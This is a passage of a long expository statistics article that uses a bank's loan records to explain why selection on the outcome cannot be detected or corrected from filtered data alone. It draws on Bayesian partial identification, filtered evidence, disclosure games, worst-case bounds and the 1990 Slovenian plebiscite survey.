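For an example of the last possibility, suppose a coaching firm helps people raise their credit scores before they apply and has an arrangement with the bank, which accepts its clients more readily. Having a coach doesn't affect repayment and is unrelated to spending habits. But among applicants with the same score, those with a coach tend to have worse habits, because coaching raised their scores. The bank's borrowers with that score will therefore default more often than its applicants with that score, even though nothing that causes default influenced the bank's decision. The score is a collider, as in Berkson's paradox.

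Where the test fails, the theorem says that no procedure can recover the distribution "without adding assumptions". The analyst in the theorem has only the graph and the selected data, and knows nothing about the shapes of the relationships between variables, the acceptance rates or the population outside the sample. Bareinboim and colleagues point to methods that assume more. James Heckman's 1979 correction, for example, assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors, and many machine learning methods assume that the selection probabilities can be modelled. These methods can succeed where the test fails because of their added assumptions, so their answers are only as reliable as those assumptions. The same paper gives conditions for recovery with outside data, which a later section covers.

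### Can the data at least show that selection depended on the outcome?

A bank that can't correct its estimate also can't, in general, tell from the data that something is wrong. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof has four steps, which the loan example can illustrate.

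1. Fit a model with outcome-dependent selection to the data. Suppose the result is world A, with a default rate of 30% and acceptance rates of 90% and 30%.
2. Rewrite the fitted model so that it describes accepted and rejected cases separately. In world A, 72% of applicants are accepted, 12.5% of the accepted would default, and 75% of the rejected would default. In general, the model becomes a product of three factors: the probability of each pattern of missing values, the distribution of the observed values given the pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given both.
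3. Replace the distribution of the missing values. The figure of 75% came from the model's assumptions, since the bank has no data on how rejected applicants repay. If outcomes are missing at random, rejected applicants default at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same file, so the replacement is 12.5%.
4. Check that the replacement exists, is unique and leaves the fit unchanged. The probability of the observed data depends on the 72% and the 12.5%. For a rejected applicant, the probabilities of default and repayment add up to one, whatever they are, so they drop out.

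The result is world B. An analyst who started with a different outcome-dependent model that reproduced the same 72% and 12.5% would also reach world B.

The theorem also covers more complicated data, such as medical studies in which patients leave at different times. The replacement for a departed patient's next measurement then comes from patients with the same history who stayed. When gaps can occur in any variable and in any order, the replacement may have no simple formula, but a computer can find it by repeated approximation.

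Any statistical test for outcome-dependent selection that uses only the bank's records must give a positive result equally often in loan worlds A and B. If the designers limit false positives to 5% in world B, the test will detect the selection in world A at most 5% of the time.

Tests for selection on the outcome can give clear results if the analyst restricts the permitted models. Suppose an analyst assumes that an outcome follows a bell curve in the population, but the observed values are lopsided. Selection on the outcome may then be the only explanation left. The missing-at-random counterpart would explain the same data with a lopsided population, which the analyst has already ruled out. Molenberghs and colleagues acknowledge that this counterpart usually falls outside the standard families of models. They conclude that evidence for or against outcome-dependent missingness exists only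 within a chosen family, and that data can't be used to establish whether the family is plausible. Bareinboim and colleagues say observations can reveal selection bias in special situations, through particular patterns in the causal graph, but describe detection as rare.

Researchers draw different practical lessons from this. Molenberghs and colleagues, based partly on a Slovenian opinion survey, consider missing at random a sensible main assumption and suggest using the counterpart either as the basis for conclusions or as one scenario among several. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the widespread use of the assumption a prominent case of "incredible certitude" and blames the belief that research must deliver a single number to be useful. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that a model and its counterpart fit equally well.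 A bank has a reason from outside the records to doubt world B if its officers interviewed the applicants and were hired for their skill at doing so.

### Why more data, a bigger model or a similar population does not help

More data reduces sampling error, a common source of error in machine learning, but would not correct the estimate of 12.5% in world A, where the true rate is 30%. The estimate's 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points with 720 loans and 0.24 points with 72,000, so the true rate lies far outside both ranges.

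Another common cause is a model class that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. A more flexible model fixes this but makes the base distribution and filter harder to identify, because it allows more pairs of them that would produce the same filtered data. Restricting the candidates can leave only one pair, but that pair will be wrong if the restriction is wrong.

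The result also differs from the best-known impossibility theorems in machine learning about changes of population. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that receives labelled cases from a source population and unlabelled cases from a target population, where it has to make predictions. A bank with selective labels is in a similar position, with its borrowers as the source and all its applicants as the target. The theorems hold even under covariate shift, where the relation between features and outcome is the same in both populations.

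One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points along a line. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered points, which are all labelled 1 in one world and all labelled 0 in the other. The learner sees the same data in both worlds. Whatever labels it assigns to the even points, its error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, so it is wrong on at least half of the target in one of them. Covariate shift holds trivially in both worlds because no point occurs in both populations, so no label can conflict. The populations are also similar by a common measure, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each.

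The proof has the same form as the one for worlds A and B, but the learner fails for a different reason. In the setting Ben-David and colleagues study, selection does not change the relation between features and outcome, and the learner fails because it has no labels for the points that matter. In the loan example, the learner has plenty of labels for applicants with this file, but they are unrepresentative.

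The paper also shows that giving more weight to training cases that resemble the target, a standard remedy for selection on features, can increase error. In two tasks with indistinguishable training data, reweighting cuts the error on the target from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that covariate shift and the existence of one classifier that works well on both populations are not enough for adaptation to succeed unless the populations are also close.

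Part of the difficulty in domain adaptation is sample size. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible points grows. They also describe settings in which large samples, mostly unlabelled, are enough. But worlds A and B would be exactly as hard to tell apart with an unlimited supply of the bank's records as with 1,000 applications.

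### What changes if the family of distributions is known

Many pairs of base distribution and filter fit the same data, so researchers have asked which restrictions leave only one. Assuming that the base distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve) with unknown mean and spread is not enough if the filter can be anything. For example, two bell curves of equal width with centres 1.35 standard deviations apart can yield the same distribution after filtering. Each curve's filter keeps every case where that curve is the lower of the two, and elsewhere removes just enough cases to bring it down to the other curve. Both filters keep half of the cases.

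*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) uses this construction for filters that keep every value in some unknown set and drop all others. The proof imitates partial thinning by tossing a coin for each point on the line to decide whether it belongs to the set. Because draws from a continuous distribution practically never repeat, nobody can distinguish a sample filtered this way from one thinned at random. The paper concludes that if a share α of the cases survives, no estimate can be guaranteed to come within (1 − α)/2 of the true distribution, where distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The halving is the same as in the 8.75-point bound. If tiny intervals replace the single points, as in a remark in the paper, an extremely large sample could reveal the difference.

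Sets built from countless coin tosses are unusual filters, and simpler ones are easier to handle. In *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019) recover the bell curve without knowing the set, and their method's performance depends on how much boundary the set has. According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024), if the set comes from a family with VC dimension V (a measure of complexity that is 2 for intervals on a line), roughly V/ε + d²/ε² cases contain enough information to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional bell curve to within ε. That paper also examines whether an algorithm can extract this information in a reasonable time.

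Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, 2026) extend this to filters that accept cases with some probability. Their target is the average effect of a treatment on a whole population when the data cover only a selected part. Their main theorem is that the effect is identifiable if and only if any two permitted combinations of treatment assignment, outcome distribution and filter that imply different effects also imply different observed data. This nearly restates the definition of identifiable, and they present it mainly as a common language. They also confirm that the condition fails in general. The new content is the families of distributions for which they say it holds.

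One family combines densities of the form e to the power of a polynomial, such as the bell curve, with filters that keep everything in some region and nothing outside it. The surviving data show the curve within the region, which is enough to determine the polynomial everywhere. For filters that accept with some probability, Qiu and colleagues require every case to have a chance of selection above some fixed d > 0. If two base distributions produce the same data through such filters, the ratio of their densities must stay between two positive limits. For two different bell curves, the ratio goes to zero or infinity in at least one tail, so only one bell curve can fit. This argument doesn't apply to the pair of thinned bell curves above because their filters accept almost nothing far out in one tail.

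Qiu and colleagues make the same claim for Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak, but it seems too strong in that case. If two Laplace distributions have the same width and their centres are one scale unit apart, the ratio of their densities stays between 0.37 and 2.72. A filter that accepts each point with a probability between 13.5% and 100% can then make one distribution look exactly like the other, even though their means differ.

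*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) reaches a similar condition for missing data. Its proof starts from the fact that selection in any equivalent account must be proportional to the ratio of two densities, as in the formula for s′ above. The answer is unique in families where no two different members have a ratio that stays between fixed positive limits. A yes/no outcome has no tails, so if both probabilities are positive in each of two worlds, their ratios always stay within such limits and the condition fails. Knowing the family therefore doesn't help separate worlds A and B, where every applicant has the same file.

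When the features vary, an assumed curve can sometimes replace tails. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) studies counts whose average grows exponentially with the features, with normally distributed errors in the selection process. It proves that the relation between the features and the average count is identifiable without a variable that affects selection alone. As the features move in a direction that makes selection nearly certain, the distorting factor approaches one, so the cases at that extreme show the true relation. Extending that relation to everyone else relies on the assumed exponential curve. If the curve has a different shape among people who are unlikely to be selected, the selected cases at that extreme will not show the difference.

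Even when the base distribution and the filter are identifiable in theory, they can be hard to estimate in practice. Qiu and colleagues tested their methods on health records from the American *All of Us* research programme, using outcomes they generated so that their conditions held. After selection, about 2,500 of 10,000 people remained. The methods reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it. During fitting, the estimates of the outcome distribution and the filter could drift without settling, so Qiu and colleagues added a penalty that favours the weakest selection compatible with the data. Applying such a penalty to the loan records would lead to world B, whether or not the officers had been selective.

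## Does it help to be Bayesian and model the filter?

A Bayesian analyst gives each possible account of the world a prior probability and updates it as data arrive to get a posterior. Each account can include the filter, so the analyst can assign probabilities to many pairs of base distribution and filter instead of assuming that borrowers are a fair sample of applicants. But if two pairs are observationally equivalent, the records can never change how probable one is relative to the other.

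### Two worlds that stay equally likely

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two pairs are the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods:

P(p₁, s₁ | data) / P(p₂, s₂ | data) = [P(p₁, s₁) / P(p₂, s₂)] × [P(data | p₁, s₁) / P(data | p₂, s₂)].

With truncated data, the likelihood depends on the pair only through q. With selective labels, it also depends on s(x), the share of cases kept at each x. If two pairs agree on q, and also on s(x) when labels are selective, their likelihood ratio is 1 for any data set, so the data never change the odds between them.

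Loan worlds A and B produce the same observed data. In world A, 30% of applicants would default and the officers spot many of them. In world B, 12.5% would default and the officers choose at random. An analyst who starts by giving each world a 50% probability will still do so after a million applications. The analyst's estimate of the default rate will stay at 21.25%, the average of the two worlds' rates.

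The analyst can still learn other things. Suppose there is also a world C, in which 20% of applicants would default and the bank accepts 72% of them at random. The analyst initially gives C a probability of 80%, and A and B 10% each. A record of 720 loans with 90 defaults is about 1.4 million times as probable in A or B as in C. After seeing it, the analyst gives C a probability of almost zero, and A and B almost 50% each. The analyst has learned a lot about borrowers, but the record doesn't help distinguish A from B.

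### What the posterior converges to

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a Bayesian can always analyse a model that isn't identifiable if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show how this affects the quantity of interest. Let φ stand for everything the data can determine, and θ for the target. For the bank, φ consists of the share of applicants accepted and the default rate among borrowers, and θ is the default rate among all applicants. The posterior for θ is

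P(θ | data) = ∫ P(θ | φ) P(φ | data) dφ.

As data accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the true φ. The data never change the first factor, which is part of the prior, because θ doesn't affect the likelihood once φ is fixed. The posterior therefore converges to the prior distribution of θ given the true φ. Moon and Schorfheide trace this insight to a 1974 paper by Kadane. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) similarly proves, for a wider class of methods, that the data locate a region and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

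In the loan example, let r be the default rate among rejected applicants. With enough records, the analyst knows that 72% of applicants are accepted and that 12.5% of these default, so

θ = 0.72 × 12.5% + 0.28 × r = 9% + 0.28r.

Since r can be anything from 0 to 100%, θ can be anything from 9% to 37%, a range econometricians call the identified set. The table shows the posterior that an analyst with unlimited records would reach under each of three priors. Each 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability and leaves out 2.5% at each end.

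| Prior | Final estimate of θ | Final 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All values of r equally likely | 23.0% | 9.7% to 36.3% |
| All values of θ and of both acceptance rates equally likely | 20.6% | 9.4% to 36.0% |
| r probably near 25%, twice the borrowers' rate | 16.0% | 10.0% to 25.2% |

The first two priors both seem to express ignorance, but they lead to different answers. More data would shrink this difference if the quantity were identifiable, but it isn't, so the difference is permanent. An analyst who calls a prior "flat" has still made a choice, because a prior that is flat in the default rate of rejected applicants is not flat in the officers' acceptance rates.

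More data can even increase the disagreement between two analysts. Suppose both start with the same beliefs about θ, centred on 20%, but one is sure that the officers accept future defaulters a third as often as future repayers, and the other is sure that they choose at random. As the records accumulate, the first analyst's estimate approaches 30% and the second's approaches 12.5%, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same loans. Loh and Phelan (2016) show that this can happen quite generally when the data have fewer dimensions than the model that generates them. Two people with different priors may then disagree more as they see more data, and never reach agreement.

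### Why credible intervals can miss the truth

The third prior in the table gives a probability of about 0.1% to r being 75% or higher, so it does not rule out world A, where r is 75%. But its credible interval settles at 10.0% to 25.2%, which excludes world A's true default rate of 30%, and further loans will not change that.

*On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) analyses when this happens. In an ordinary identifiable model, a 95% credible interval contains the truth in about 95% of large samples. In a partially identified model, the interval converges to a fixed range that either contains the truth or doesn't, so its coverage in large samples is either 100% or 0%, except when the truth lies exactly on the boundary.

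The 95% intervals still have 95% coverage on average over the prior. If the true state of the world were drawn at random from the analyst's prior, separately for each of many banks, the intervals would contain the truth for 95% of the banks. This holds exactly at every sample size, even without identifiability. But it is a weak assurance for a single bank, because it assumes that the analyst's prior matches how often each state actually occurs across banks.

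The analyst also can't check the prior by seeing how well it predicted the observable part of the data. Gustafson proves that the truths missed by a limiting 95% interval have a prior probability of 5% at every value of the identifiable quantities, whether the prior made that value likely or unlikely. An analyst who guessed the borrowers' default rate almost exactly is no better protected against a bad guess about rejected applicants than one whose guess was far off.

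The misses can also be hard to recognise. One of Gustafson's examples is a trial in which some people take the treatment and others refuse it, whatever group the researchers assign them to. The trial can't show how the refusers would have fared with treatment, or how the people who always take it would have fared without it. With flat priors, the interval for the average effect misses only if these two unknowns are extreme in opposite directions, and even then it doesn't always miss. The average effect is often unremarkable in these cases, so the analyst can't rely on a strange-looking answer as a warning.

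Moon and Schorfheide show that frequentist confidence sets, which don't use a prior, extend beyond the estimated identified set to allow for sampling error at its edges, while a Bayesian interval can lie strictly inside it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore calls these Bayesian intervals too narrow from the frequentist perspective. Gustafson has defended the extra detail in the posterior because it can distinguish plausible from implausible values within the set, and he later examined how much this detail helps with decisions in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2014). It should help if the prior reflects real evidence, such as the repayment records of a similar bank that once lent to everyone, but it is an artefact if the prior is just a convenient formula.

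One safeguard is to show readers how much of the answer came from the data and how much from the prior. The published version of *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012) recommends reporting the estimated identified set and the conditional prior alongside the credible interval. Another approach puts a prior only on what the data can determine and computes a posterior for the whole identified set, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does for models of choices among a few options. Robust Bayesians use many priors at once. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes sets of priors that agree on φ but can differ on everything else. With unlimited loan records, the estimates from such a set would fill the range from 9% to 37%, so the analyst would avoid relying on one arbitrary prior but would not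 get a single answer.

### Whether simplicity can break the tie

Two hypotheses can fit the data equally well without being equally plausible. Scientists routinely prefer the simpler one, and a Bayesian can build this preference into the prior. A common way is to give each hypothesis a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description.

This does break the tie between A and B. World B has one acceptance rate (72%) and world A has two (90% and 30%). If stating a second rate takes ten more bits, B starts out 1,024 times as probable as A, and more data never changes that ratio. The analyst therefore keeps estimating 12.5%, with 99.9% confidence. This is correct if the officers choose at random, but if they are good at their jobs, the analyst is almost certain of the wrong world. The constant filter starts out more probable because it is shorter to describe, whichever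 world is the real one.

Defenders of simplicity priors can point to theorems on how well such priors predict. Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight w. The analyst's probability for any data set is a weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses give it, so it is at least w times the true hypothesis's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the analyst's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w), however much data there is. In the example with worlds A, B and C, A and B have a combined weight of 0.2, so an analyst in either of them loses at most 2.3 extra bits over any number of applications.

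But the theorem guarantees only good forecasts of the next filtered record. To forecast the bank's records, a program needs to know only how often an application ends in a repaid loan, a default or a rejection. It can forecast them perfectly without containing any default rate for rejected applicants. An analyst who firmly believes in the wrong world can also make good forecasts of these records.

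Simplicity is more useful when the filter leaves a recognisable pattern in the data. If test scores follow a smooth bell curve down to 60 and then stop abruptly, a cutoff at 60 is a much shorter explanation than a population that happens to contain nobody below 60, and probably a better one. A yes/no outcome among applicants with identical files can't show a pattern like this. Simplicity might also favour world A once the analyst considers why the bank pays for interviews, but that reason comes from outside the loan records.

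### What it means to be shown something

Leaving the filter out altogether is a more basic mistake, which the Monty Hall problem illustrates. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. An analyst who ignores how the host chose which door to open would give doors 1 and 3 a 50% chance each, because the prize was equally likely to be behind any door.

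Whether this is right depends on how the host chooses. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares three hosts who each show the contestant the same empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch. Switching then wins with a chance of two in three if the host chooses at random whenever both unpicked doors are empty. If he always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hold the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

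Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the mistake to conditioning in the wrong space. The "naive space" lists the possible states of the world, here the three positions of the prize. The "sophisticated space" lists combinations of a state and what the contestant sees in that state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space accounts for the host's rule and gives the correct answer. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer only under coarsening at random, which requires a message to be equally likely in every possible state in which it is true. Missing at random is a special case. For the bank, the message "no outcome recorded" is compatible with both repayment and default, so an analyst may treat it as uninformative only if it is equally likely for both.

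They show that this requirement often can't hold. In another puzzle, two of three prisoners are to die, and prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. Naive conditioning raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. For this to be right when the jailer says "b", the jailer must always say "b" if b and c are both going to die. But then the answer "c" would tell a that he is certain to die, so no rule for the jailer makes naive conditioning correct for both answers. In general, naive conditioning is guaranteed to be correct only if no two possible messages can be true in the same state.

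Even so, if only finitely many messages are possible, even a long series of them can't show that coarsening at random fails. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any distribution of messages is compatible with coarsening at random, although this may require giving probability zero to some states that looked possible. Molenberghs and colleagues' theorem on missing data has the same practical consequence.

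The sophisticated space doesn't help someone who doesn't know the selection rule. Suppose the host always opens an empty door, and opens door 2 with probability t when doors 2 and 3 are both empty. Once he has opened door 2, the chance that the prize is behind door 3 is 1/(1 + t), which ranges from 50% to 100%. Contestants who don't know t can't compute their chances, but they can see that switching never lowers their chance of winning. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops update rules for problems in which the rule that selects the message is unknown.

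### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who choose what to report. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

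| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance | 89% |
| Reports three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. The listener should therefore condition on a speaker with a particular rule having said these words, not just on what the words mean.

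The post's main example is a "clever arguer", hired to persuade a buyer that a box contains a diamond. The arguer may leave things out but may not lie. Suppose a box with a diamond has three to six favourable signs and an empty box has zero to three, with each number equally likely. The buyer starts at 50%. The first sign raises this to 57%, the second to 67% and the third to 80%, because each rules out some of the ways the box could be empty. If the arguer then stops, the probability falls back to 50%. If he had stopped after two signs, it would have dropped to zero, although both signs were genuine and favourable.

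In the comments, one reader proposed that the buyer should start with a low estimate to offset the bias to come. Yudkowsky replied that the estimate starts at 50%, rises as the arguer talks and drops sharply when he finishes. Another reader, "g", added that the buyer can learn something before the arguer finishes, since weak opening points are probably his best. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes a statistical model with the same property. In the model, arguments are draws from a normal distribution, and once it accounts for censored draws, an argument below the current estimate can raise that estimate.

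Yudkowsky also warned against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who know a debate well have usually heard their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to assume an opponent is hiding more. Similarly, the loan records are a biased sample, but 90 people did default, so there were at least 90 defaulters among the 1,000 applicants under any theory of the filter.

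### A limit on modelling every possible speaker

A listener who doesn't know the speaker's rule could put a prior on all possible rules and learn which one applies. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that this is impossible in full generality, even if the speaker is honest. The argument assumes four things about the listener:

- A computer could calculate the listener's probabilities.
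- The listener trusts the speaker, so that P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
- The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- The listener gives some credence to every rule for choosing claims that a computer could follow.

One such rule is to list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the speaker keeps following this rule, the listener's credence in it can pass 50% after finitely many claims. From then on, the listener must believe that the speaker will probably claim any given theorem eventually. Since the listener trusts the speaker, the listener must also give each theorem a probability above 50% and its negation a probability below 50%. A computer could then separate all provable statements from all refutable ones by calculating the listener's probabilities. Logicians have proved that no program can do this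 if the axioms are consistent, so no listener can meet all four conditions.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked why the listener couldn't simply be wrong about which statements are theorems. Demski answered that Bayesian belief rules this out. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will make a claim, anyone who gives the hypothesis more than 50% probability must also give the claim more than 50%, even if they haven't worked out the implication. The commenter then objected that the problem has little to do with filtering and comes from requiring the listener to foresee every output of an endless process. Demski largely accepted this and agreed that, as research, the result would be better presented as a limit on how rich a learner's hypotheses can be. But he maintained that it causes trouble for the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

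The critic's reading seems right, and the result is no obstacle to a bank with a handful of possible filters and a yes/no outcome. But it does rule out handling unknown filters by including all of them in the prior. In practice, an analyst has to choose a restricted family of filters, and the conclusions depend on that choice.

### When silence is informative

Listeners can learn a lot from what a speaker leaves out if they know what the speaker wants. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If they paid 50 for a product whose seller stayed silent, every seller with a quality above 50 would prove it. The silent sellers would then have an average quality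 of 25, so buyers would pay only 25, and every seller above 25 would prove their quality too. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Buyers end up knowing the quality of every product, even though sellers disclose it only when doing so raises their price.

The result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has proof. If half of all sellers have none and buyers can't tell which, a silent seller may simply lack proof, and the process stops early. Sellers who have proof disclose it if their quality is above about 41, which is also the price buyers pay when the seller is silent. The disclosure results avoid Demski's problem because the seller's known motive leaves only one rule of disclosure that makes sense, so neither calculation requires a prior over every possible rule.

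Loan officers want to avoid defaults, and that motive is informative even though they aren't trying to persuade anyone. If they choose at least as well as chance, rejected applicants would default at least as often as borrowers, so the default rate among all applicants would be at least 12.5%. If all 280 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate would be 37%. The officers' foresight was imperfect, since 90 of the loans they accepted ended in default. Their motive therefore indicates the direction of the error in the records, but the size of that error depends on their skill.

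### What the Bayesian gains

A neural network trained on the 720 loans gives no sign that its figure of 12.5% might not apply to the people the bank rejected. Developers often train several networks from different random starting points and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, but with more data they would all converge on 12.5%.

A Bayesian who has modelled the filter and considers all values of r equally likely would instead report a range of 9.7% to 36.3%, and could attribute its whole width to not knowing how rejected applicants would repay. The benefit comes from modelling the filter, since a Bayesian who assumes from the outset that outcomes are missing at random gets 12.5% with an ever narrower interval, just as the networks do. Grünwald and Halpern mention a method by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein for analysts who are unsure of that assumption. It puts a prior on a number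 α that measures how far selection departs from coarsening at random, with α = 0 meaning no departure.

Stating this ignorance can change what the bank does. Suppose the bank loses money on any group with a default rate above 20% and is deciding whether to lend to the applicants its officers reject. If it relied on the network's estimate of 12.5%, it would lend to all 280. A Bayesian who gives worlds A and B equal credence expects 43.75% of them to default, the average of 75% and 12.5%, and would advise against lending. The bank could test which world it is in by lending to ten rejected applicants chosen at random. It would expect seven or eight defaults in world A and one or two in world B.

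## How much can be said when the filter is unknown?

A bank that has no prior it trusts can still report the range of default rates that fit its records. The range may be wide, but apart from sampling error it contains the true rate, however the loan officers made their decisions. Assumptions about those decisions narrow the range, and the bank can show how much of the answer depends on those assumptions.

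### Worst-case bounds

The overall risk among cases with features x is an average of the risk among the cases kept and the risk r(x) among the cases excluded:

p(1 | x) = s(x) × q(1 | x) + (1 − s(x)) × r(x).

With selective labels, the records determine everything on the right except r(x), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in the two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

s(x) × q(1 | x) ≤ p(1 | x) ≤ s(x) × q(1 | x) + 1 − s(x).

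Economists associate such bounds with Charles Manski, who wrote about them in 1989. For the loan applicants, the bounds give the identified set from the last section, 9% to 37%.

The range is 28 points wide because the bank rejected 28% of the applicants. A bank that rejected 5% would have a range of 5 points, and one that rejected 90% would have a range of 90 points and so would have learned very little. Neither the number of applications nor the quality of the model affects the width.

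Calculating the bounds requires knowing how many cases the filter excluded. Without that count, any default rate strictly between 0 and 100% is consistent with the 720 loans.

Real data also have sampling error. Goetghebeur, Molenberghs and Kenward (1999), in *Sense and sensitivity when intended data are missing*, use a sample of 787 pregnant women in Kenya, of whom 52 tested positive for HIV and 699 tested negative. The status of the other 36 is unknown, so the share with HIV in the sample is between 6.6% and 11.2%, which they call an interval of ignorance. To allow for sampling error as well, they take the lower 95% confidence limit for the lowest estimate and the upper limit for the highest, which gives about 4.9% to 13.4%. With a hundred times as many women and the same proportions, this wider interval would shrink to about 6.4% to 11.4%, but no sample size would make it narrower than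 the interval of ignorance.

### The Slovenian plebiscite

One well-known survey lets researchers compare worst-case bounds and several models of the missing answers with a later official count. On 23 December 1990, Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia. About four weeks earlier, interviewers for the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession from Yugoslavia, and whether they would attend the plebiscite. The survey asked about independence and secession separately because Slovenia could have become independent within a confederation.

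The authorities counted everyone who did not attend as a no vote. The government therefore wanted to know what share of people would both attend and vote for independence. Many interviewees answered "don't know" to at least one question.

| Will attend? | For independence | Against independence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,439 | 78 | 159 |
| No | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Don't know | 144 | 54 | 136 |

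The 1,439 people in the first cell count as yes. Another 196 count as no because they planned to stay away, opposed independence, or both. The remaining 439 could count as either. The worst-case lower bound counts them all as no, which gives 1,439/2,074, or 69.4%. The upper bound counts them all as yes, which gives 1,878/2,074, or 90.5% (Molenberghs and colleagues give 90.4%).

Donald Rubin analysed the survey with Stern and Vehovar in 1995. The table shows their main estimates. The last column gives the share of the 439 unresolved people who would have to count as yes for each estimate to be right.

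| Method | Yes share | Implied yes share among the 439 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who answered all three questions | 92.8% | 111% |
| Missing at random, two questions | 89.2% | 94% |
| Missing at random, all three questions | 88.3% | 89% |
| Non-ignorable model | 78.2% | 42% |
| Plebiscite result | 88.5% | 90% |

The first method, complete-case analysis, gives an estimate of 92.8%, which no way of filling in the missing answers could produce. It drops everyone with a missing answer, including 91 people who certainly count as no because they answered no to either attendance or independence. Comparing the estimate with the bounds is enough to detect this mistake before the vote.

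The missing-at-random models assume that people who said "don't know" resemble those who gave the same answers to the other questions. Under these models, someone who favoured independence but didn't know whether they would attend probably would, because nearly all the other supporters said they would. In the non-ignorable model, the chance of a "don't know" depends on the answer the person would otherwise have given to that question, not on their other answers. This model missed the result by about ten points, while both missing-at-random models came within one point. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar concluded that missing at random is generally the more plausible assumption in carefully designed surveys.

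The survey data alone would not have singled out the right model. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables*, warn that choosing an identifiable model narrows the possible explanations until sampling error seems to be the only uncertainty left. Nine such models gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them reproduced the counts of attendance and independence answers perfectly, yet their estimates, from about 75% to 87%, were all too low. In Goetghebeur and colleagues' table, the model whose estimate (88.4%) was closest to the result fitted the counts less well than these four. Molenberghs and colleagues later replaced each of the four with its missing-at-random counterpart, which fits equally well, and got 89.2% every time.

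Partly relaxing a model's assumptions did not guarantee a range that contained the actual result either. Goetghebeur and colleagues tried two models in which "don't know" on one question could depend on the answers to both. One gave estimates from 76.2% to 89.3%, and the other from 76.6% to 88.3%. The second range just missed the actual result until they allowed for sampling error.

The plebiscite is evidence that assuming that data are missing at random can work well, but it's a weak test of the assumption because nobody knows how the 439 people voted. If the sample was representative and everyone with definite answers acted on them, about 90% of the 439 must have attended and voted yes. But if 3% of the 1,439 declared supporters stayed at home or changed their minds during those four weeks, all 439 must have voted yes, and both missing-at-random models would have come close to the result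 partly by luck.

The survey also had advantages that the loan records lack. Most people with a missing answer had answered at least one related question, which helped to predict the missing one. And nobody with inside knowledge of how people would vote chose whose answers to record. Loan officers do use inside knowledge of how likely applicants are to repay, so the Slovenian result gives little reason to assume that rejected applicants would repay as often as borrowers.

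The worst-case bounds were 21 points wide, but they would have been enough to answer the main political question. Even if every unresolved person had counted as no, 69% would have attended and voted yes, a clear majority.

### Limiting the strength of the filter

Between assuming nothing about the filter and assuming that it ignores the outcome, an analyst can limit how strongly selection depends on the outcome. Suppose that neither outcome is more than Γ times as likely to be accepted as the other:

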